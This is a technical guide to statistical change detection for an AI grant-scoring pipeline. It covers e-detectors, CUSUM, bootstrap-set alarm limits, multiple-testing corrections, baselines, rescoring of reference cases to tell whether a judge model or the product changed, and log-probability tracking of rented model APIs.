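With restarts, the operator can guarantee a minimum average time before a false alarm, but can no longer use Ville's inequality to cap the chance of ever having one. After t scores, the operator has put in t units, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is at most t. The total therefore takes at least A scores, on average, to reach A.

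The difference matters for a pipeline that runs for years. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 370 days has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in the first year, and over a long enough period a false alarm is certain. That may be acceptable if investigating an alarm takes an hour. If each alarm suspends all grants, a cap on the probability of a false alarm may be worth the longer detection delays it causes.

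An operator can restart and still keep the cap by giving each new account a smaller stake than the last, with all the stakes adding up to no more than 1. Accounts that open late then take longer to grow. The next table gives rough delays for a rise of 0.3 points in the foundation's scores, using λ = 1. The stakes in the row with a cap shrink slightly faster than 1/t.

| Promise | Delay if the change comes after 100 days | Delay if it comes after 1,000 days |
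|---|---|---|
| Average run length of at least 100,000 scores (500 days) | 4.3 days | 4.3 days |
| At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 6.7 days | 7.7 days |

With the cap, the delay has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically, so the cost is modest here.

CUSUM is closely related to these accounts. For normal data and a shift of one standard deviation, z − 0.5 is the logarithm of the best possible bet, and the upper sum is the logarithm of the richest account. The limit h = 5 corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or 148. The general theory therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 148 for the upper sum, but for normal data it is actually about 930. The guaranteed figure is lower because it also holds when the data are not normal.

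Shin and colleagues tried their method on the points difference in each game of the basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers from 2010 to 2018. No standard distribution fits such data well, and both the average and the variance differed from season to season. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's old average was −1 or lower. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

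### When the old mean is unknown

The betting formula needs the old mean θ, which may not be available for a new pipeline. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their method also doesn't require users to know in advance whether scores will rise or fall.

The software runs an e-detector for every possible value of θ and takes the smallest total, so an alarm sounds only when no single mean fits the whole stream. If the foundation's mean goes from 6.2 to 6.5, the scores from before the change are evidence against a constant mean of 6.5, and the scores from after it are evidence against 6.2.

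Saha and Ramdas simulated 4,000 streams of normal data for each size of shift. The change came after 500 observations, and the average run length was at least 1,000. They compared their method with repeated confidence sequences, an earlier method that starts a new series of confidence intervals at every step and sounds an alarm when no value lies in all of them.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Theoretical benchmark | Non-partitioned e-detector | Repeated confidence sequences |
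|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

CUSUM's delay of 10.4 for a shift of one standard deviation is shorter, but CUSUM is given the old mean and has a shorter average run length.

Another of their experiments suggests that monitoring scores works better than monitoring verdicts. The mean rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the old mean was known, and the alarm level was 100,000. The median detection delay was 153 observations for yes/no data and 28 for scores that clustered around the new mean. The betting strategy adapts to the variance, so it detects the change sooner when the data are less noisy.

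The method needs a long enough stretch of data from before the change. Saha and Ramdas proved a limit on any detector that caps its chance of ever giving a false alarm without knowing the old distribution. If the foundation's scores rose by 0.3 points after only 20 applications, a detector with a 5% cap would have at most a 32% chance of ever finding the change, even with unlimited later data. A fault in the first hours of a new pipeline could therefore become part of the baseline. The exact method also slows down as the stream grows, because it must update an account for every possible starting point. Feeding it daily averages would keep the computation manageable.

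### Learning what to look for in text

A pipeline's written reasons can change while its scores stay the same. An operator who monitors only the length or tone of the text may miss other changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns what to monitor as the texts arrive.

At each step, the software uses past texts to guess when a change might have happened, and trains a classifier to tell the texts before that point from those after it. It then applies the classifier to the next text and to a calibration set of 30 texts from before monitoring began. If r is the new text's result minus the calibration average, the total evidence becomes

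Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + 0.5r)

If nothing has changed, the new text should, on average, look no more changed than the calibration texts, so the evidence should not grow faster than the money paid in. The software may revise its guess as often as needed, as long as it does so before processing the next text and never trains on the calibration texts.

The lower bound on the average run length holds exactly only as the calibration set becomes very large. In simulations without a change, the method met every target with 30 calibration examples, but with 10 it fell short of the longest target, 10,000 observations.

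Zhou and colleagues tested several versions on three kinds of data:

- In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in a separate test the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%.
- In clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, the change was a real update to the AI system that drafted the notes.

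One version used embeddings. Another had a language model propose yes/no questions about the texts, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and a third averaged the evidence from both. The paper plots detection delays over a range of false-alarm settings. The question version was fastest on the reviews, and only slightly slower than a detector that knew the true change in advance. The combined version was fastest on the bird data. On the clinical notes, the combined and embedding versions were fastest, probably because the update changed the structure of the whole draft. Monitors with a fixed target were generally slower, including one for reviews whose target was a written description of ambience.

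The questions also helped explain the change in the clinical notes. The language model classified 93% of drafts from before the update as containing unnecessary non-clinical information, compared with 60% of drafts from after it. Many of the doctors had independently reported less of this information in the new drafts.

These results come from short streams. The streams of reviews and photographs had 50 items before the change and 300 after it, and a stream that ended without an alarm counted as a delay of 300 items. Zhou and colleagues ran the versions that use a language model only 30 times per test. They did not measure how often those versions raise false alarms on unchanged streams, but inferred from the design that the same limit applies. The language model that answers the questions must stay the same, because a change in it could cause an alarm. The median cost was $2.26 per stream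 of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes.

### Assumptions about independence and the old mean

| Method | What it needs to know about the old data | What it assumes about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, moving average, CUSUM | Mean and standard deviation | Independent observations, for the standard run lengths |
| ADWIN | Nothing | Independent scores |
| E-process or e-detector for bounded scores | Mean | The expected next score equals the old mean, whatever came before |
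| Non-partitioned e-detector | Nothing, but it needs enough data from before the change | Independent observations in the main version |
| Monitoring-by-betting | A calibration set of about 30 examples | Independent texts |

The condition for bounded scores is weaker than independence, since the variance or the shape of the distribution may depend on earlier scores. But a pipeline with a memory store can still violate it. If neighbouring scores are positively correlated, a gambler who bet on a rise after every high score would make money even if the pipeline had never changed.

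Saha and Ramdas offer a partial solution for yes/no verdicts. Their detector allows the chance of approval to depend on the previous verdict and looks for a change in that dependence. Suppose the foundation had always funded 51% of applications after an approval and 24% after a rejection. The detector would treat this pattern as normal and respond only if either rate changed. Saha and Ramdas proved bounds on its false alarms and delays but did not test it in simulations. It also doesn't account for dependence on verdicts before the previous one. For the other methods, the operator has to adjust the alarm limits for correlated scores or remove the correlation before monitoring.

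## Setting thresholds and choosing a baseline

Every alarm rule needs settings: how large a difference triggers it, how many scores it uses, and which past scores count as normal. A workable order for choosing them is as follows:

1. Decide the smallest change that would matter at the cut-off.
2. Set a yearly budget of false alarms.
3. Calculate how many scores it takes to detect that change.
4. Set the alarm limit by simulation on past data.
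5. Test the alarm on planted changes, which are artificial changes of known size.

### The smallest change and the false-alarm budget

The effect of a small shift depends on how many applications score close to the cut-off. About 40 of the foundation's 200 daily applications score between 6.5 and 7.5, so a rise of 0.1 points moves about four of them above the cut-off of 7, and a rise of 0.3 moves about 12. If the foundation's reserve can cover up to 12 extra grants a day until the next budget review, 0.3 points is a sensible choice for the smallest shift that matters. The foundation might also watch for a fall in the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.5, which would mean about six fewer grants a day.

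The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst spends half a day on each one, three a year is manageable. Testing once a week at the 5% level gives 2.6 false alarms a year, which is within that limit, but testing every day gives 18.

*A Change-Point Based Control Chart for Detecting Sparse Changes* (2021) states the false-alarm budget as the chance of any false alarm in a fixed period, rather than as the average run length (the average time until a false alarm). The average run length depends on the window size and on autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own earlier values), and it takes longer to simulate. The choice also affects planning, because even if false alarms average one a year, there is a 26% chance of two or more in any given year.

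### How many scores a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size. Suppose the foundation compares the means of two windows with n scores each, and wants 80% power at the 5% level. Chance alone gives the difference in means a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), and the alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 1.96 of these. For 80% of the differences to exceed that limit after a real shift of δ, the shift must be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it:

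δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ = 1.8 and δ = 0.3, n is about 565, or just under three days of applications in each window.

A similar calculation works for the standard deviation. If scores are normal, the logarithm of a window's standard deviation has a standard error of about 1/√(2n), so the difference between two windows has a standard error of about 1/√n. A fall from 1.8 to 1.5 changes the logarithm by 0.182, so detecting it takes (2.80/0.182)², or about 236, scores per window.

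| Change | What the operator compares | Scores in each window |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises from 6.2 to 6.5 | Means | 565 |
| Mean rises from 6.2 to 6.5 | Funding rates | 930 |
| Mean rises from 6.2 to 6.35 | Means | 2,260 |
| Standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 1.5 | Standard deviations | 236 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many scores, which is a reason not to aim for more sensitivity than the foundation needs. A long reference period reduces the number of recent scores needed. With 6,000 reference scores, about 297 recent scores are enough to detect a rise of 0.3. However, 80% power means missing one real change in five at the first comparison, and raising it to 95% would take about 936 scores in each window.

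The figure of 236 is less reliable than the others because it assumes normal scores. For other distributions, the operator should multiply it by (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution, which would need about 590 scores.

### What correlation does to these figures

All of these figures assume independent scores, but a pipeline that reads its own earlier scores will usually produce correlated ones. To correct for this, let ρₖ be the correlation between scores k places apart. The variance of the mean of n scores is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by n². Each score pairs with itself once, and there are 2(n − k) ordered pairs of scores k places apart, so the variance is

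(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. If each score depends directly only on the one before it, as in the simplest memory loop, then ρₖ = ρᵏ. For a large n, the bracket becomes

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.3 this factor is 1.86, so the foundation needs about 1,050 scores in each window instead of 565. The effect on the standard deviation is smaller: for normally distributed scores, the factor is (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²), or 1.20, which raises the requirement from 236 to about 283.

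The short formula can badly underestimate the effect of correlation that is weak but widespread. Suppose every pair of scores from the same day has a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because the provider's servers behave slightly differently from one day to the next. The variance of a daily mean is then 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99 times as large, and the foundation needs about 1,690 scores in each window. Someone checking neighbouring scores would find a correlation of 0.01 and probably dismiss it. Calculating the standard deviation of the daily means directly is safer. In this example it would be 0.22 instead of the 0.127 expected from independent scores, a difference that would be obvious in a month of data.

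### Setting the limit from past data

Simulation gives a limit without a formula for the scores' distribution or their correlation. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets CUSUM limits by the bootstrap, drawing repeated samples, with replacement, from past observations. But drawing scores one at a time loses their order, which removes any correlation from the simulated data.

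Block resampling keeps the correlation by drawing runs of consecutive scores. For the foundation, it would work like this:

1. Take six months of past scores, in order, from a period with no known fault.
2. Draw whole weeks at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial year.
3. Run the complete alarm rule on that year and count the alarms, all of which are false.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.
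5. Raise the limit if the average exceeds the budget, lower it if the average is below, and start again from step 2.

Using whole weeks as blocks preserves any weekly cycle, such as weaker applications on Mondays, if every block starts on the same weekday. Tied scores need no special treatment because the blocks contain the real scores.

Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*, used this method on sunspot counts from 21 observatories between 1947 and 2013. The counts are correlated because a sunspot can last for months, and they are not normally distributed. They drew blocks of 27 days, about one rotation of the Sun, and found that a CUSUM limit of 8.5 gave an average run length of 200. For independent normal data, the same settings would give a limit of about 2.9, which would have caused far more false alarms on this series.

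The same effect would be milder for the foundation. Suppose it runs CUSUM on daily means and sets k to 1.18 standard deviations of the daily mean, which is half of a 0.3-point shift. The figures below come from a standard approximation for normally distributed data.

| Scores | Limit h | False alarms a year | Average days to detect a rise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.1 | 1 | 2.4 |
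| Correlation of 0.3, same limit | 2.1 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Correlation of 0.3, corrected limit | 4.0 | 1 | 4.1 |

Ignoring the correlation would produce 11 false alarms a year instead of one. Correcting the limit adds less than two days of delay, which seems worthwhile.

The main choice in block resampling is block length. Longer blocks preserve correlation better but represent the mean and variance of the data less well, as *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) explains. In the simple loop with ρ = 0.3, the correlation practically vanishes within six scores, so one-day blocks would be long enough if there were no weekly cycle. A store that slowly accumulates a bias can link scores over months, and a six-month history contains too few blocks of that length. Resampling also reuses only past data, so if the past six months contain no funding deadline, the limit will not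 allow for one.

### Testing the alarm on planted changes

A limit that meets the budget may still miss the changes that matter, so the operator should insert some such changes into the artificial years and check how many the alarm detects and how quickly. The foundation can add 0.3 to every score from a random day onwards. If scores must be whole numbers, it can instead raise a random 30% of them by one point, which has nearly the same effect on the mean. To simulate a fall in spread from 1.8 to 1.5, it can move every score one sixth of the way towards 6.2.

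A change can be a jump, a gradual trend or an oscillation. Mathieu and colleagues added all three to their resampled series, then trained a classifier to identify which one had caused an alarm. It was right for 86% of simulated cases held out from training. A separate model's estimates of the size of the change were off by 26% on average. Accuracy on real deviations is harder to judge, because nobody knows the true shape of most of them.

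Altering saved scores tests only the alarm, not how a real change would feed back through the memory store. A fuller test is to change the prompt in a separate copy of the pipeline, with its own memory store, and let the copy score a few weeks of applications.

### SHIFT-JEV as a worked case

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, followed most of this procedure for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the possible topics of a news story. They used the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each test stream had 200 familiar items followed by 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a changed source.

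They ran three types of detector. CUSUM tracked signals from single decisions, such as the model's confidence, how unusual the input was, or an estimated risk of error. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checked for changes in the estimated risk in windows of 25 items. A chi-square test compared the mix of chosen answers in windows of 50 items with the mix in the reference data. For every detector, they simulated 200 unchanged streams, recorded the highest value each stream reached, and set the alarm level so that at most 5% would exceed it.

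The next table gives, for three of the detectors, the share of streams in which each found the change when all later items came from the changed source. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model.

| Detector | New subject area | Different mix of correct answers | Altered list of options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on unusual inputs | 97%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
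| CUSUM on estimated risk | 99%, 97% | 0%, 0% | 36%, 20% | 7%, 3% |
| Chi-square on chosen answers | 97%, 94% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

When the mix of correct answers changed, each item still looked familiar and the model's confidence did not change. Only the chi-square test detected the change reliably, after about 36 items. This gives a funder a strong reason to monitor the verdicts even if it already tracks the model's confidence.

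On fresh unchanged streams, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across the 12 combinations of detector and model. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their simulated levels were somewhat optimistic. But the average rate was 5.2%, very close to the 5% target, so chance could explain much of the range. When a threshold is set for a 5% rate using only 200 simulated streams, its true rate can easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 5,000 streams, the true rate would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the target.

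Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a grant pipeline. The changes were mostly large and sudden, so detecting a new subject within about 13 items doesn't show how quickly a 0.3-point shift would be detected. The models also judged each item without a record of earlier ones, so the streams lacked the dependence between items that memory creates. The 5% target would also need adjusting, because a 5% chance of a false alarm in every 400 applications would give the foundation about nine false alarms a year.

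### Many checks at once

Suppose the foundation tracks four measures in each of ten fields and tests all 40 every day at the 1% level. If nothing changes, it can expect 40 × 0.01 × 365 = 146 false alarms a year. People would probably start ignoring the alarms within a month.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed number of false alarms equally among the checks. For three false alarms a year, each of the year's 14,600 daily checks gets a level of about 0.02%, and the limit rises from 2.58 to 3.71 standard deviations. This works even if the checks depend on each other, because expected numbers of false alarms still add up, but each check needs about 77% more data to keep 80% power.

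False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator sorts the day's 40 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at most rq/40, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms. The checks with the r smallest p-values raise alarms. With q at 10%, a single check needs a p-value of 0.25% or less to raise an alarm on its own, but eight checks can all raise alarms if each has a p-value of 2% or less. This makes the procedure well suited to detecting changes to the model or prompt, which tend to affect many fields at once.

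However, limiting the daily false-discovery rate does not keep false alarms within a yearly budget. When nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a rate of 10% means at least one false alarm on 10% of days, or about 36 days a year if the checks are independent. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes methods that cap the false-discovery rate over unlimited time, but like their single-stream counterparts, they detect late changes more slowly.

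Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a finite average run length rules out a cap on the false-discovery rate, because when nothing has changed, anyone who stops at the first alarm has only false alarms. They propose letting the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. An operator who accepts a 5% false-discovery rate over 400 steps would use a level of 0.05/400.

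A simulation study compared several alarm rules on 100 streams, using the running evidence totals of e-detectors. The Bonferroni rule raised an alarm for a stream when its total reached 800,000. The false-discovery rule required a total of only 800,000/r when r streams had totals at least that large. In the tests with a change, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101.

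| Rule | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps with no change | Steps to find 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to find 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False-discovery control | 3% | 85 | 77 |

False-discovery control clearly outperformed Bonferroni here, especially when many streams changed. An operator who only needs to know that something has changed can detect it sooner by combining the streams. In another of their experiments, methods that raised one alarm for the whole system were usually faster because they did not have to identify the affected streams. The foundation should therefore chart its overall mean as well as the mean in each field.

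A two-level scheme of warning and action is easier to explain to staff. Suppose the software logs a warning whenever a check passes its 1% limit. It repeats the check on new scores the next day and calls a person only if the result passes the limit again in the same direction. If the days are independent, the 146 warnings a year would lead to only 0.7 false calls. A shift large enough to trigger a warning 80% of the time would lead to a call by the second day 64% of the time. The Bonferroni limit would detect the same shift within two days 62% of the time, but with three false alarms a year. The two-level scheme's advantage shrinks if the memory store can carry a chance fluctuation over to the next day.

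Many of the 40 checks are also correlated, since a field's funding rate moves with its mean score. This makes Bonferroni limits stricter than necessary. To find a better limit, the operator can build artificial years by resampling whole weeks with all 40 measures kept together, record the most extreme result in each year, and set one limit from those extremes.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline is a single reference period that new scores are compared with for as long as the pipeline runs. A moving baseline is a recent period, such as the last 30 days, that shifts as new scores arrive.

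*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two on a simulated group of five agents that answered 50 questions and learned from each other. The correct answers to ten questions changed from time to time, so agents that worked well had to keep changing their answers. At each step, the researchers summarized the state of the whole group as one number and charted it with limits at two and three standard deviations.

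With fixed limits from steps 100 to 300, the number later drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were only adapting to new facts. With limits from the previous 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits. Helm and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from a changing environment need moving limits. The comparison is a useful illustration, but it charts a single simulated system, and the summary number for each step also depended on later steps, which an operator monitoring a live system would not have.

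A moving baseline can hide slow change by absorbing it. Even a sudden, lasting shift is visible only until the window fills with new scores. With a 30-day window, a sudden rise of 0.3 would look like a rise of 0.2 after ten days and be invisible after 30.

It makes sense to keep both baselines, because the combination says more than either alone.

| Fixed baseline | Moving baseline | Likely explanation |
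|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough to detect |
| Alarm | Alarm | A recent change |
| Alarm | No alarm | An older or gradual change |
| No alarm | Alarm | A return to the old level, for example after a repair |

The foundation could also handle a legitimate trend the way Mathieu and colleagues handled the solar cycle. Solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, so they divided each observatory's count by the median count of all the observatories at that time. The foundation could subtract the median of its ten fields' mean scores from each field's mean score. This would remove the effect of a general rise in the quality of applications. It would also hide any model update that raised every field's scores equally, so the foundation should use it only alongside a chart of the overall mean.

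### How much past data a baseline needs

A short baseline causes more false alarms because its mean and standard deviation are uncertain. Helm and colleagues give the exact rate for independent normal data. With limits at three standard deviations and estimates from 200 days, a daily chart gives a false alarm on about one day in 320, close to the rate of one in 370 when the mean and standard deviation are known. The rate rises to one in 160 with 30 days and one in 53 with ten.

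CUSUM is more sensitive because it adds up the same small error every day. If the foundation estimates its old mean from 30 days of scores, the estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.023 points. An error of that size would cut the average run length of a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 from 465 days to about 215. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) uses resampling to widen the limit to allow for this uncertainty, for example so that the average run length is at least 100 with 90% probability.

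The operator should also avoid choosing only the calmest weeks. Mathieu and colleagues estimated the normal pattern from the six most stable observatories, but set the alarm limits using a larger group of 12 that had small deviations. Limits based only on the six most stable observatories would have been too sensitive for ordinary use.

### When to reset the baseline

A reset replaces the fixed baseline with newer scores. It is justified when the operator knows what changed, intended or accepted the change, and has checked that the new decisions are sound. A new rubric, a different scoring scale or wider eligibility rules can meet these conditions. Frequent alarms alone don't justify a reset, because the alarms may be correct. Some software resets its baseline automatically, as ADWIN does when it deletes older scores after an alarm. The operator should log those resets too.

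The operator should record each reset's date and reason, who approved it, and the mean, standard deviation and funding rate before and after. The operator should also keep the original reference scores and compare every new baseline with them. Five resets that each accept a rise of 0.2 points would together raise the foundation's mean score from 6.2 to 7.2 and its grants from 66 a day to about 109, even though each reset may look harmless on its own.

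After a reset, there are few new scores to set limits from. The foundation could wait several weeks for more, or it could have the new version score 1,000 past applications before launch, without saving the results in the memory store. Scoring past applications would give it a provisional baseline on the first day, and it could replace that baseline once enough new applications had arrived.

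## Finding which part of the pipeline changed

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the cause could be the applications, the model, the prompt, the memory store or the surrounding code. The operator can compare the logged scores and the funding rate with earlier ones without calling the model. If the scores look the same but the funding rate has moved, the fault must be in the cut-off or the code that applies it. To separate the other causes, the operator has to score known cases again.

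### Reference cases

Reference cases are a fixed set of cases that the pipeline rescores at intervals. Their text never changes, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the pipeline and not from the applicants.

Rescoring reference cases also takes far fewer scores than comparing new applications, because differences in merit between cases cancel out. The difference between an old and a new score of the same application has a variance of 0.72, twice the run variance of 0.36. For two different applications, the variance is 6.48. Detecting a rise of 0.3 points with 80% power therefore needs about 63 reference cases, compared with 565 applications in each of two windows.

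The foundation might choose 200 past applications. If it chose them all at random, only about 40 would score within half a point of the cut-off, where small changes in score alter verdicts. It could instead choose 100 at random, to represent the usual stream, and 100 from close to the cut-off. If it also wants to check each field, it needs more cases, because with ten in a field it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.75 points or more.

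Several people should score each case without seeing the pipeline's score. Reviewers agreed so weakly in the data from Thelwall and colleagues that a single reviewer's score would be mostly noise. The operator can detect a change without human labels by comparing new scores with the pipeline's own earlier scores. This comparison is more precise because disagreement with the reviewers adds no noise. The labels help the operator judge whether the new scores are better or worse.

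As with any rescored application, the results must stay out of the memory store, and the search must skip the case's own earlier record. Otherwise, anchoring on the old score would hide part of the change. If the model gave the old score a weight of 0.3, a change that should raise scores by 0.3 points would at first raise them by only 0.21.

Reference cases go out of date when the rubric changes or new kinds of application arrive. The foundation could replace 20 of them each quarter and score both the old and new cases for a month, so the comparison has no gap. If the rubric changed, people would have to relabel the whole set.

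### Two alarms and a rule for naming the cause

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) turned this idea into an automatic rule. The paper considers a company that uses a strong language model to judge its product's answers. If the judge's scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

Li runs two e-processes. The main one tests for a fall in the product's quality. A cheap model scores every answer, and the strong judge scores about 30% of them to correct the cheap model's errors.

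The other e-process uses 200 reference items with human labels. After every fifth answer, the software draws one of these items at random and has the current judge score it. If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Let q be the original judge's average gap and λ the size of the bet. After each item, the software multiplies the evidence for a harsher judge by 1 + λ(q − g) and the evidence for a more lenient one by 1 − λ(q − g). With R qualities to score and a permitted false-alarm chance of α, the alarm sounds when any of these measures of evidence reaches 2R/α, which is 100 for five qualities and an α of 10%.

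The rule then gives one of three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither alarm sounds.
- **Judge**, if the reference alarm sounds first, sounds alone, or sounds no more than W items after the main alarm.
- **System**, meaning the product, if the main alarm sounds and no reference alarm follows within W items.

W is a waiting period that gives the reference alarm time to fire. If the judge and the product have both changed, the rule is designed to report a change in the judge, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the product.

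A change in the product cannot affect the reference items. If only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is therefore at most α, however long the stream runs. The chance of wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the product has no such guaranteed limit.

### What the rule got right and wrong

Li tested the rule on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries that people had already rated. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300.

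To test a version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, mostly upwards. The rule attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, and never to the product. The median delay for the chatbot answers was 498 items, or about 100 reference scores. Li acknowledges that the lack of wrong verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main monitor responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

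In a harder test, Li told the original judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when undecided between two. The judge's scores fell, which could set off the main alarm even though the product was unchanged. With W at 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. With W at 50, it made that error in 29 streams. The prompt lowered the scores of summaries more than those of chatbot answers, and with W at 300 the rule was right in all 120 summary streams.

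In half of these streams the product had also got worse, but Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict. An operator who gets that verdict should therefore check the product again after dealing with the judge.

Li also compared the reference e-process with two older methods on the same reference scores. The first, which Li describes as the industry default, was a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every new score. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a limit set using 60 unchanged streams. The results for chatbot answers were as follows.

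| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The detection rates seem to leave out alarms raised before the change. That would explain why the e-process's rate is 97% here but 60 out of 60 in the main test, and why the z-test's rate is 73%, since 16 of its 60 alarms came too early.

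### How often to score reference cases

The rule identifies the wrong part of the pipeline when the main alarm sounds more than W items before the reference alarm. In one test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and kept W at 50. With 50 reference items, one of which was scored after every 20 answers, the main alarm sounded about 300 items too early, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 streams. It never made this mistake with 200 reference items and one scored after every five answers.

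Suppose a model update raises every score by 0.3, and the foundation uses CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 on the daily mean for all applications and the daily mean for the reference cases. The chart of all applications would sound an alarm after a little over three days. The delay for the reference cases depends on how many the pipeline scores each day.

| Reference cases scored each day | Average delay |
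|---|---|
| 5 | About 9 days |
| 20 | About 3.5 days |
| 50 | A little over 2 days |

With five a day, the foundation could spend nearly a week believing that its applicants had improved.

It can avoid most of this problem by scoring all 200 reference cases as soon as the main alarm sounds. The average difference from their old scores would have a standard error of 0.06, so a shift of 0.3 would be obvious the same day. Routine scoring is still worthwhile, because the effects of a stricter model and a stronger set of applicants could cancel out in the main chart.

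### From a product's judge to a pipeline's scorer

In Li's setting, the judge only monitors the product, so finding that the judge has changed is a reason to distrust the alarm. The foundation's model makes the decisions, so if its scores on reference cases have changed, applicants are being treated differently and the alarm is more serious. The applications correspond to Li's product, and the foundation has to watch for both rises and falls in scores.

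Unlike Li's judge, the foundation's pipeline has a memory store, so its reference scores depend on which records the search retrieves. The foundation should score each reference case twice, once with the records the search found when the case was added to the set and once with the records it finds now.

| All applications | Reference cases with original records | Reference cases with current records | Likely cause |
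|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | Steady | Different applications |
| Changed | Steady | Changed | Memory store or search |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Model, prompt or serving software |
| Steady | Changed | Changed | A change in the pipeline that the applications happen to offset |

If only the scores with current records have changed, the operator can compare the lists of records that the search returned. A new search model can pick different records from an identical store.

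Averages can hide changes in individual scores. When Li changed the judge's version, the average score for correctness moved by only 0.008, but the two versions gave the same score to only 70% of the chatbot answers. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary noise between runs. The foundation should therefore count how many reference verdicts have changed and compare that with how many would differ between two runs of the old pipeline. An unchanged pipeline would give a different verdict on a second run for about 27 of 200 randomly chosen cases.

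### Detecting a change in a rented model

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can change a rented model's configuration and still consider it the same model.

The single-token test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect such changes cheaply. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Even for an unchanged model these vary slightly, for example because the provider processes each request alongside other users' requests. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each of the n tokens that appear, and compares two periods:

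S = (1/n) Σ |new average − old average|

For example, suppose three tokens had averages of −0.40, −1.50 and −2.80 last week, and −0.55, −1.20 and −2.90 this week. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, so S is 0.18. A permutation test on the two weeks' requests then shows whether chance could explain that value.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as one extra training step. They measured accuracy as the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

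| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the two most accurate methods overlap, so the clear advantage over the algebra questions is cost.

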